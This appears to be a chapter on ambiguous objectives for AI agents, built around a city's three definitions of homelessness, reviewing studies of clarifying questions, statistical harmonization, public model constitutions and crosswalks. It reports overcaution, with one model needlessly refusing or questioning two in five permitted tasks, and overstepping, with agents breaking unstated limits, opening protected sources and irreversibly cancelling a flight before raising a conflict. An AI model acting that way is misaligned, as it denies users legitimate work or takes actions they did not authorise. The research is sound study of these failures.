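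The formula's other input is the probability the agent assigns to each reading. An agent that considers only definition 2 in effect gives it a probability of 1, which makes the value of asking zero, so the rule cannot help an agent that has failed to notice the ambiguity.

### How often systems notice and ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask about it. They used 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators had marked questions with several plausible answers. They asked ten language models to judge whether each question was ambiguous and, separately, to answer it.

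Most models recognized 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when they had to judge whether a question was ambiguous. When they had to answer the questions, even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so in at most about 5 per cent of ambiguous cases. All ten models are now old: six OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and two versions of Qwen2.5.

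The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent recognition was a tendency to say "ambiguous". The second prompt told them to answer, which discourages questions. But Su and Cardie found that supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask clarifying questions even less often, although the passages could not show which question the user had in mind. Models may similarly treat a well-stocked housing database as a sign that the request is clear.

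Su and Cardie compared the reasons that the models and people gave for calling a question ambiguous. People often pointed to scope. For example, a question about where fighting happened in the First World War could call for a continent, a front or a single battle. Models mentioned scope much less often than people did and were more likely to mention names shared by several people or things. The city's three definitions of homelessness also differ in scope.

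In a second experiment, described in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users leave scope out of their queries to deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. They first collected queries from three junior researchers who had reworded their questions after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query added information missing from the first. Of these first queries, 45 per cent lacked scope, such as a period, place or population, and 37 per cent lacked precise terms.

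Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three research benchmarks, creating a test called UNDERSPEC-DR. They ran both versions of each question through DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools, and scored every answer on how well it covered the original question. Removing all the details cut scores by 26 to 65 per cent, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

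A reader who checked every citation could still have missed that a report answered a different question. For the two agents that cited sources explicitly, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. One question was about using nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

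The next table shows how the agents responded to questions from ResearchQA, the largest of the three benchmarks, after Wen and colleagues removed all the details.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Agents stated assumptions more often on DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu did so in 51 per cent of cases. When only the scope was missing, none of the three agents asked the user in more than 1.7 per cent of cases on any benchmark. An agent asked to research "homelessness" without a definition would lack much the same information.

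Stating an assumption did not seem to help. In three of four conditions, quality fell further below the full-question level in runs that stated an assumption than in runs that showed no awareness of an omission. Wen and colleagues suggest that the cases may have differed in difficulty. The omissions that agents missed may have been mild enough for a natural guess to be right, while those they noticed may have left more doubt about what the user wanted.

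The experiment cannot test this explanation, because the agents determined which cases fell into each group. A fairer comparison would have one agent answer the same query with and without stating its assumption. The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can object to it. In the formula above, the scores measure the result when *q* is zero.

Agents that can act on a computer also tend to guess. Shayegani and colleagues wrote 30 desktop tasks with ambiguous or missing details, including the one with two scripts, and tested nine models from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models showed an intention to act on a guess in 74.0 per cent of these tasks and carried it out in 42.6 per cent. The rate of such intentions ranged from 56.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 90.0 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until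 the tasks reliably produced this behaviour, so the figures don't measure how often models guess in ordinary use.

An agent that notices one gap in its target may miss others. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that, in logic problems with hidden variables, models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. However, they tended to underestimate how much was missing, and their estimates got worse as more variables were hidden. An agent with this fault might learn that people in temporary accommodation count as homeless but not go on to ask about people who are about to lose their homes.

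### Unclear goals and unclear limits

An agent that has misunderstood its goal may get stuck, which someone will notice, or it may finish the job and look successful. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these outcomes using 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each task came in a full version and six others, each with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for example, a request for an exact line count became a request for a suitable summary.

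The researchers combined five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) with four harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds information to a model and runs its tools. With three attempts at every combination, there were 20,160 runs. Completion means the agent produced the intended result by the required steps, compliance means it stayed within the intended limits, and success means it did both. All figures in the table are percentages.

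| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success if users had replied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
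| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. When constraints were unclear, the agents finished the work but broke rules along the way, so completion fell by only 2.1 points while compliance fell by 73.0 points.

Some of that drop follows from the design, because the evaluators enforced restrictions even when the request left them out entirely, and an agent is unlikely to follow a rule it hasn't been told. But agents could have asked before opening a protected source, and they rarely did.

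A wrong definition of homelessness would probably resemble an unclear constraint more than a missing goal. The agent would still produce a complete plan within budget, but the plan would leave out people it should have included.

The last column of the table is an estimate, because nobody replied to the agents' questions. For each run where an agent asked a question, the researchers substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of that task. This assumes that users would supply everything missing and that the agent would use it properly. Even so, compliance with unclear constraints rose to only 30.1 per cent.

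The estimates also suggest that agents ask fewer useful questions when a goal is vague than when it is missing. For vague goals, restoring the full level of success would have added 51.5 points, and the agents' questions would have recovered 6.6 of those points, or 13 per cent. For missing goals, the questions would have recovered 24.1 of 64.0 points, or 38 per cent. A vague request for "a suitable summary" or for a reduction in homelessness looks complete enough to act on.

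In AM-Bench, how often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. With the NullClaw harness, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of the runs with unclear tasks, and with the other three harnesses they asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent. Developers may therefore be able to make an agent ask more often by changing its harness, without retraining its model. However, the best harness for one model was sometimes a poor one for another.

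### Too few questions and too many

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks, which produced 285 incomplete versions. They gave agents a simulated user who knew the missing details and could answer questions. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and GPT-5.2, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

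On a set of tasks involving many different software tools, Opus 4.5 solved every original task. When researchers removed information from the tasks, it solved 47 per cent without asking the user questions and 78 per cent when it could ask. It still fell short of its original performance, even though the user could supply everything that had been removed. Poor questions are one likely reason, since an automated review found that agents often packed several questions into one or failed to ask for enough information.

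GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on these tasks, but Sonnet 4.5 gained more than twice as much per question. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of trials and Sonnet 4.5 in 73 per cent. GPT-5.2 did better on software repairs, where it asked in 81 per cent of trials and raised its score from 69 to 91 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent of those trials and gained nothing.

A single sentence from the user can influence how often an agent asks questions. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 trials. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124, and the gain from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. The agent also asked less when the missing detail was easy to infer, which suggests that it had some sense of how useful an answer would be.

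Replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", sometimes caused the agents more problems than deleting it, because they made confident wrong assumptions. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) found a similar weakness in agents that write code. The benchmark altered 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing technical requirements or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Most of the eleven agents tested, which included GPT5-Coder and Claude Opus 4.1, struggled with the vague terms. GPT5-Coder needed an average of 1.5 turns of conversation to clear up a missing requirement, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4.

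An agent that asks about everything would do well on a test made up only of unclear requests. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by pairing tasks. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task that the agent should carry out and a slightly altered version in which it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acted or always asked would get half the tasks right but no complete pairs.

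Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, getting both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On pairs that tested ambiguous actions, it scored 33.3 per cent, and GLM-5 scored highest, at 53.3 per cent. Most failures came from models going ahead when the request was unclear. On the ambiguous-action pairs, the models did the right thing 37 percentage points more often on the clear task than on the ambiguous one.

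Liu and colleagues tried an obvious remedy by adding a strict instruction to three models' prompts to check that each request was unambiguous, and to refuse or ask for clarification if it was not.

| Model | Both tasks right, before | Both tasks right, after | Needless refusals or questions, before | Needless refusals or questions, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 62.9% | 5.4% | 11.5% |
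| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 58.2% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 51.2% | 18.8% | 40.7% |

The instruction helped the two models that had been too ready to act. Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and with the instruction it held back on two in five of the tasks it should have carried out. A city that added the same sentence to every agent's prompt could improve one agent and make another tiresome to work with.

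When an agent asks can matter as much as how often it asks. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Asking was much less useful by then, because no answer could bring back the reservation. The value-of-information rule also implies that agents should hold back more when a mistake would be hard to undo. The models showed no sign of this, correctly holding back on 58.5 per cent of unclear tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email, and on 61.8 per cent of those that only required a report.

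### Training an agent on the value of its questions

Prompts change how often an agent asks questions, but they do not teach it which ones are worth asking. The training method CLEAT is meant to teach this by measuring the effect of each question. It starts several runs from the same point in a task, with the same simulated user. In some runs the agent must first ask about a particular detail, such as a travel date, and in the others it continues as normal. The question's value is the difference between the average results of the two groups.

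A small model called the controller learns to predict these differences, while the agent learns from the same runs how to use the answers. After training, the controller proposes the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise the agent continues, and it can still ask its own questions.

This value differs from the 0.44 in the city example, which assumed the agent would choose the best programme once it knew the definition. A less capable agent might ignore or misuse the answer, making the question worth less. An agent that gets better at guessing also has less to gain from asking. The controller therefore needs new measurements as the agent improves. Freezing it early in training lowered average scores in all six settings where the researchers tried this.

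Huang and colleagues report that CLEAT, used with the small open model Qwen3-4B, had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7 per cent, compared with 50.5 for the best alternative and 26.7 for the untrained model. Its judgements of whether an instruction was complete were right 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 for the best alternative.

They also tested whether informative questions differ from useful ones. One variant replaced the controller's predictions with an estimate of how much each answer would reveal about the user. CLEAT did better than this variant in all six settings. In airline and telecom customer service, the variant did worse than using no guidance, possibly because its questions used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

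On requests with missing information, CLEAT still resolved every necessary point in only 34.9 per cent of cases, although 48.4 per cent of its final answers were correct. All the users were simulated, and training required replaying a conversation from the same point many times, which is difficult with real people.

### When the principals give different answers

In most of these experiments, one interpretation is correct and the agent has to find it. AM-Bench compares every run with one intended task, even when the wording also fits other tasks. UNDERSPEC-DR scores answers against the original question, LHAW's simulated user knows exactly which details the researchers removed, and CLEAT gives each user a single hidden goal. The experiments therefore show much more about how well agents handle definitional uncertainty than about how well they handle definitional conflict.

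Pu and colleagues acknowledge that LHAW leaves out conflicting context and requests with several valid interpretations. They also discarded altered requests that had become different tasks. For example, removing the ages from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a valid request to find all users. An agent that reads "reduce homelessness" as definition 1 and runs a sound outreach programme has also completed a valid task, but two of the city's three principals meant something else.

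Now suppose that each of the three definitions belongs to a different principal, and no rule determines which one governs. The agent asks all three principals and learns each definition exactly, but the scores do not change. No programme scores 1.00 under more than one definition, and rehousing still has the highest average, 0.56. The gain of 0.44 depended on one definition being the right one. The equal shares used to calculate the 0.56 average are now weights on the three principals' views, and nobody has agreed to them.

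Asking only one principal could be worse than not asking at all. If the agent's only contact is the principal who holds definition 1, it will ask a sensible question, get a clear answer and choose outreach. Under equal weights, outreach averages 0.33, less than the agent would have scored by choosing rehousing without asking anyone, yet a benchmark with one user would count this as a success. The agent would also record the question as answered, and the other two principals might never learn that it had been asked.

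AgentAbstain includes tasks with conflicting constraints, which are closer to the city's problem. Averaged over the 17 models, agents carried out 90 per cent of the consistent versions correctly but recognized the conflict as a reason to stop in only 41 per cent of the contradictory ones. But each contradiction came from a single user's instructions, and that user could remove it by dropping one of the demands. In the city, no principal can drop another's definition unless a rule ranking the principals lets one of them decide.

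Asking every principal is still worthwhile, because they may disagree less than they seem to. Two principals who describe homelessness differently may give the same answer about a family living in a hotel. Fourati and colleagues noted that people also revise their views when they see what follows from them, so an agent might do better to show each principal the results of the four programmes than to ask for an abstract definition. The principal who holds definition 1 may not have realized that outreach achieves nothing under the other two definitions.

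## Agreeing on one shared definition

If the city's three principals still disagree after seeing what each programme would achieve, they can try to agree on one definition for the AI system to use. Statistical agencies have done this kind of work, called harmonization, for decades. Their experience shows why it often stalls and what people give up when it succeeds. More recently, AI developers have asked members of the public to help write a common specification for how a chatbot should behave.

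### How statistical agencies choose a standard

In late 1979 a television journalist asked three directors at Statistics Canada, the national statistical agency, why it had published three different counts of the country's families. Priest (2010), in *The Struggle for Integration and Harmonization of Social Statistics*, recalls that each director defended their own figure. One of them drew an orange three ways on a blackboard (whole, cut in half and peeled) and explained that each count showed the family from a different side, for different users. The journalist accepted this but replied that other users needed figures that fitted together, and that if the agency could not provide them, it should at least explain the differences.

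An agency that wants a single standard must first find out which definitions people already use. The harmonization team at the UK's Government Statistical Service calls this stage Discovery. To prepare new standards on sex and gender identity, the team reviewed the questions in existing surveys, held listening events and consulted the departments that produce official figures (Government Statistical Service, 2024). In the Alpha stage, the team drafts questions and tries them out in interviews, and in Beta it tests them on a large scale.

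The team also has to decide which differences serve a purpose. Some are accidental. When Priest worked on immigration figures, even sources that defined immigrants the same way often sorted them into different age groups, only because separate teams had designed the surveys. The UK's two definitions of sex do serve a purpose, because they follow two different laws. Biological sex means sex at birth, which is how the Supreme Court interpreted the Equality Act in April 2025. Certificated sex also takes account of any change made through a Gender Recognition Certificate. Producers of official figures needed data that matched each law, so the standard that the Government Statistical Service published in October 2026 names both concepts.

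Consultation can reveal more needs than one standard can meet. The Government Statistical Service (2025) asked whether its question on ethnicity needed more tick boxes and received 1,433 responses. Including requests made in other ways, people asked for more than 180 additional groups. Assessors scored the evidence of need for each group and checked whether written-in answers or other questions, such as the one on religion, could supply the data instead. Seven requests went forward, including boxes for Sikh, Somali and Latin American, but none is certain to appear in the final question. Extra boxes make a form longer and its results harder to compare with earlier ones. The review began in 2022, and the team now expects to confirm any new boxes in spring 2027, with large-scale tests still to come.

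Testing matters because respondents may misread a question even when its designers agree on what it means. The 2021 census in England and Wales included a question on gender identity, and patterns in the answers suggested that some people, notably those with weaker English, had misunderstood it. The estimates lost their status as accredited official statistics in September 2024, and the team archived the standard it had based on that work.

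Some topics never get an agreed standard. The Government Statistical Service's *Harmonised standards and guidance* lists standards for age and marital status, but only guidance for the definition of a household. The Service uses guidance when common questions and definitions are not appropriate. UK statisticians reached a similar position on homelessness in 2019.

### Input and output harmonization

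*Data Harmonization* (Granda and Blasczyk, 2016) describes two ways agencies can apply a shared definition in surveys that cover several countries. Under input harmonization, every country asks the same questions and follows the same procedures. Under output harmonization, each country collects data in its own way, and the results are then mapped to a common scheme. The countries may plan this mapping before collecting data, or researchers may attempt it afterwards with data that was not designed to be comparable.

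With input harmonization, the city's shelters, schools and housing office would all ask each household where it slept last night and whether it expected to lose its home. This needs someone with authority over every agency. With output harmonization, the agencies would keep their own forms, and an analyst would use their existing records to sort people into the three groups. However, the analyst cannot recover a distinction that nobody recorded. If a school lists a child only as "homeless", the analyst cannot tell from its records whether the child lives in a shelter or with relatives.

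The European Community Household Panel used both approaches. It began with uniform questionnaires, but after the first phase a few countries switched to their own national surveys, and staff had to convert the results. According to Granda and Blasczyk, the conversion took a lot of work from people who knew both formats well. They often made ad hoc decisions about which categories to combine, and almost never used statistical estimation. In another project, covering 53 health studies, researchers could at least partially harmonize 64 per cent of a set of essential items.

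Developers who collect ratings to train an AI system face the same choice. They can give every rater one written definition, or they can reclassify the answers after raters have used their own. Reclassifying works only if raters recorded the underlying facts, such as how many people each programme would move out of each group. An overall score or a preference between two options is not enough.

### Breaks in the series

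Figures collected under a new definition can't be compared directly with those collected under the old one. If the city switched from definition 1 to definition 2, its homeless total would jump from 100 to 500 even though nobody had lost a home. Switching the other way would lower the total by 400, more than six times the reduction that rehousing achieves under definition 2, and an AI system scored on the yearly change would appear to have done extremely well.

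Statistics Canada's policy on standards, which Priest reprints, deals with this in two ways. Whenever a new standard replaces an old one, staff must publish a concordance showing how the old categories correspond to the new ones. They should also keep data in the most detailed categories possible, so they can regroup old records later. If the city keeps separate totals for its three groups, it can recalculate any past year under all three definitions. If it has kept only one total, it will need a conversion formula or a period of counting both ways.

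Statistics Canada's divisions also gave fear of a break in their data series as one of their main reasons for refusing to change their definitions. Priest accepts that this is a real concern for people who study long-term trends, but points out that outside events broke many series anyway. In the 1980s, for example, public pressure forced the agency to drop the concept of "head of household", which it had used to work out who belonged to which family.

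### Why harmonization stalled in Canada

Statistics Canada had two main definitions of a family. The "census family" was essentially the nuclear family, and the "economic family" was the extended family. The agency set up a committee to choose one or, if its members could not agree, to make sure users understood the difference. The committee met every month at first. Some members drafted proposals, while others objected that their users would not accept a change or that their publications had no room for footnotes. After a couple of years the committee stopped meeting.

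Priest blames a lack of direction from senior managers, who gave such committees no budget and put little pressure on members to agree. Government policy also required divisions to charge for their data, even within the agency, which gave each division another reason to protect its own figures.

The work advanced after 1995, when a new directorate began putting every division's definitions of social statistics into one searchable database. Some divisions resisted until senior managers ordered them to take part at their own expense. Staff writing a question on ethnicity could now see how every other survey defined it, and they needed an executive committee to approve their version before going ahead. Progress slowed when the project's funding ended in 1998. By 2010, three decades after the journalist's visit, the agency had approved 17 standard sets of questions covering nearly 60 variables.

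Priest directed much of this work and strongly advocated it, so the account may overstate what the directorate achieved. Networked computers also made the database affordable, and it is hard to say how much the managers' orders contributed. But the family committee had clear options and plenty of time and still failed, because nobody had to accept a decision.

The agency's policy allows a programme with good reasons to apply for an exemption from a standard, but the programme must then give its own version a different name. If the city adopted this rule, the outreach team could keep counting only people who sleep outside, as long as it called them "rough sleepers" and not "the homeless".

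### What agreement would cost the city

Suppose all three principals accept definition 2. The AI system then has a clear objective and chooses rehousing. Under that definition, moving 40 people off the street and into shelter doesn't count, and neither does most of what prevention would achieve.

Definition 2 selects rehousing, which takes 10 people off the street and does nothing for those about to lose their homes. The mixed programme takes 20 people off the street and reduces the group at risk by 15. Because definition 2 is wider than definition 1 and narrower than definition 3, a principal may accept it as a compromise to end the argument without realizing how much they are giving up.

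That sacrifice is easier to justify when the definitions differ by accident. If the housing office left out people in temporary accommodation only because an old form had no box for them, the office loses little by adding them. If the office left them out because its job is to stop people dying on the street, a shared definition removes that job from the objective.

### Writing a chatbot's principles with the public

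AI companies also write down what they want from their systems, in documents called constitutions or model specifications. In Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, a model picks between possible responses using written principles, such as preferring the most respectful one, and its choices help train the chatbot. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than the scattered judgements of paid raters.

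In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in AI, asked 1,002 US adults to help write a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the experiment. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates and unsuitable entries.

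Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group would agree with it:

score(*s*) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2).

A statement accepted by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other scores 0.72. One accepted by 95 and 40 per cent scores 0.38, although it would win a majority vote if the groups were the same size. The researchers took statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

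*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes this process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula offers some protection against that, because strong opposition in either group can defeat a statement. But the protection depends on how the software divides people into groups. People who share an unusual view but otherwise vote like one of the two large groups can still be outvoted every time.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. Its answers to political questions were slightly less similar to those of both conservative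 and liberal Americans than the other model's were. The researchers think this was because it more often declined to give opinions, which fits the public's wish for impartiality.

The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It does not show that the model followed the constitution, since the researchers had no direct measure of that. They also gave the model no rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

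OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. The exercise used specific cases instead of general statements. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. They also rated possible criteria for a good response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this").

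A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each used the disagreements to propose changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

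The 80 per cent figure describes the Model Spec before these changes, so it does not measure what the consultation achieved. It may also overstate how well the text matched people's views, because the reasoning model had already been trained on human preference data, which could have influenced how it filled gaps in the text. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they supported the final proposals. It also acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

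AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine offer another way to reach a shared definition, but people may endorse a mediator's draft because its wording lets them interpret it differently. Even if most of them endorse it, they may still disagree about how to apply it to a new case.

### Agreement on words and disagreement on cases

The city's principals could all agree that everyone deserves a safe and stable home, then disagree about whether to count a family sleeping in a relative's living room. Similarly, LaCroix points out that the common description of alignment as making AI act on human values does not specify whose values or by what standard. A value broad enough for everyone to share tends to leave these choices open, which makes it too imprecise to serve as an objective.

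*C3AI* (2025) describes earlier research in which training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produced a relatively harmless assistant, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. Counting homeless people requires that finer control.

Even a long, detailed specification can leave much open. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one, a user wanted a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs.

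Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. Another model scored the responses on each value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). In a varied set of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models disagreed substantially with one another on more than 70,000.

Models from different companies may disagree simply because their developers want different things. The researchers therefore looked separately at five OpenAI models that shared one specification, the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged the responses, and a response failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

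| Scenarios | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When five quite different responses all fail to meet a specification, the specification may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found requests for information that had legitimate research uses but could also be dangerous. Answering broke the principles on safety, while refusing broke the principle of assuming that users have good intentions. The researchers designed their scenarios to force such conflicts, so their results do not show how often the conflicts arise in ordinary use.

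The judges also interpreted the same text differently. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of responses. Their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. Both OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet applied a requirement to be factual, but o3 rated the response acceptable because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories.

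Somebody still has to settle such cases before training can go ahead. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave gaps, raters and training algorithms have to decide, which gives them considerable discretion. Principals who agree on wording can therefore believe they chose the definition when a rater or a model in fact determined it.

### Worked cases and revisions

Defenders of written specifications can reply that these are correctable faults in a draft. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the judges' disagreements to find where a specification needs a clearer definition or another example. A sentence on whether omitting an established theory counts as a factual error would settle the home-school case. England's rough-sleeper rule already includes a similar clarification, that a person standing next to their bedding counts as a rough sleeper.

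Before they sign anything, the city's principals could each decide separately whether 20 real households were homeless, then discuss only the households they disagreed on. Some disagreements would come from loose wording, which an example could fix. Others would remain after everyone understood the wording, and the principals would then know, before the system spent any money, that they defined homelessness differently.

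Examples also need interpretation, because new cases never match them exactly. In one Model Spec example, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. Zhang and colleagues argue that, by analogy, OpenAI's models should not have refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good. But someone could accept the tobacco example and reject the analogy, since a business plan for a legal product need not contain any false claims about medicine.

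A specification therefore needs a procedure for revising it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes an evolving document, with a process for changing individual parts in response to feedback and experience. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were following the Model Spec more closely on a set of test prompts, and said it would add cases from real use that the document did not yet fully cover. It attributed most of the improvement to better training rather than policy changes, so the result is weak evidence that revisions make a text clearer. A better test would check whether the same judges, assessing the same responses, agree more often after a revision than before it.

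Scoring the same responses under both versions would also make scores from before and after a revision comparable. Otherwise, a developer whose model complied more often after the revision could not tell whether the model had improved or the rules had become easier to follow.

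## Converting results from one definition to another

Principals who keep separate definitions may still want to interpret each other's figures. If the city's housing office reports 500 homeless people under definition 2, the outreach team will ask how many of them sleep outside, because definition 1 counts only those people. A crosswalk between the definitions can provide an estimate without changing how anyone counts. The estimate may be exact or little better than a guess, and it becomes less reliable when an AI system uses it to choose actions.

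### Tables of weights

A simple crosswalk lists which old categories correspond to which new ones. Huang (2024), in *Crossmaps*, adds a weight to each link, which is the share of the old category's count that moves to the new category, and calls the result a "crossmap". Let *x*ⱼ be the count in old category *j*, and *w*ⱼₖ the share of it that goes to new category *k*. With *n* old categories, the estimated count in new category *k* is

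*y*ₖ = *x*₁*w*₁ₖ + *x*₂*w*₂ₖ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙₖ.

The weights from each old category to the new ones must add up to 1. Everyone in the old category is then counted exactly once, so the total stays the same.

Huang's talk *Improving ex-post data harmonisation with xmap* describes software for such conversions. It includes a table showing how invented counts for 2,000 Australian workers are converted from Australia's classification of occupations to the international one.

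| Australian occupation | Workers | International occupation | Weight |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Defence force senior officer | 40 | Commissioned armed forces officers | 1 |
| Local government legislator | 300 | Legislators | 1 |
| Member of parliament | 150 | Legislators | 1 |
| Other legislator | 10 | Legislators | 1 |
| Chief executive or managing director | 1,000 | Senior government officials; senior officials of special-interest organizations; managing directors and chief executives | ⅓ each |
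| Corporate general manager | 500 | The same three occupations | ⅓ each |

The 40 officers have a one-to-one link, so only the name of their category changes. The three kinds of legislator have many-to-one links, and their counts add up to 460. If the links are right, both conversions are exact, because every weight is 1 and nobody has to estimate anything.

The official Australian table matches executives to three possible categories but does not give the share in each, so Huang uses equal weights as a placeholder. The 1,500 executives become 500 managing directors, 500 senior government officials and 500 senior officials of special-interest organizations. If 90 per cent of them ran companies and the rest were split evenly between the other two categories, the correct figures would be 1,350, 75 and 75.

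Both sets of weights add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal which is closer to the truth. It would catch the cruder mistake of giving every link a weight of 1, which would raise the count of executives from 1,500 to 4,500 and the count of workers from 2,000 to 5,000. Huang's software rejects such a table and identifies the two categories at fault.

In *Advances in Ex-Post Harmonisation using Graph Representations of Cross-Taxonomy Transformations*, Huang and Puzzello (2023) interpret each weight as the probability that a person in the old category would have been in the new one if the survey had used the new classification. A one-to-many conversion therefore estimates answers that nobody gave, much as statisticians fill in missing data.

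Combining categories gives an exact total, but separating them again requires an estimate. The city has 100 people sleeping outside and 400 in temporary accommodation, so its count under definition 2 is 500. An analyst who has only that total needs to multiply it by a weight, such as 0.2, to estimate how many sleep outside.

### Decisions inside conversion code

Someone who receives only the converted figures cannot tell which weights produced them. Researchers often record these choices only in their code or in separate notes. Huang gives the example of Anders Humlum's study of robots and jobs in Denmark, which required linking occupation codes from 1988 and 2008. Humlum found no complete official table, so he combined several published ones with links inferred from changes in workers' recorded codes. The detailed notes are on his website but not in the paper or its appendix.

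Another of Huang's examples is a script by Peter Schott and Justin Pierce that links US trade codes to industry codes and runs to more than 800 lines. Two automatic rules fill most of the gaps in the official tables. A research assistant matched the remaining codes by hand, and one line of the script corrects a typing error in the assistant's list. The script labels each match with the method that produced it, but a reader would still need a long time to check the script.

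Sometimes an auditor can recover the weights by running the code on artificial data. In industrial statistics for 1990, Romania reported a single figure for two industries, grain milling and starch production. Huang ran another research team's conversion code on a version of the data in which every reported value was 1,000. The code returned 500 for each industry, which showed that it split the combined figure equally. A later step added the two industries into one broader group, so the assumed equal split did not affect that group's total.

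The same test would work on simple conversion code written by an AI agent. If an auditor entered 1,000 people under definition 2 and the code returned 200 under definition 1, the weight would be 0.2. Code with many nested conditions is harder to test because the weights may depend on the data.

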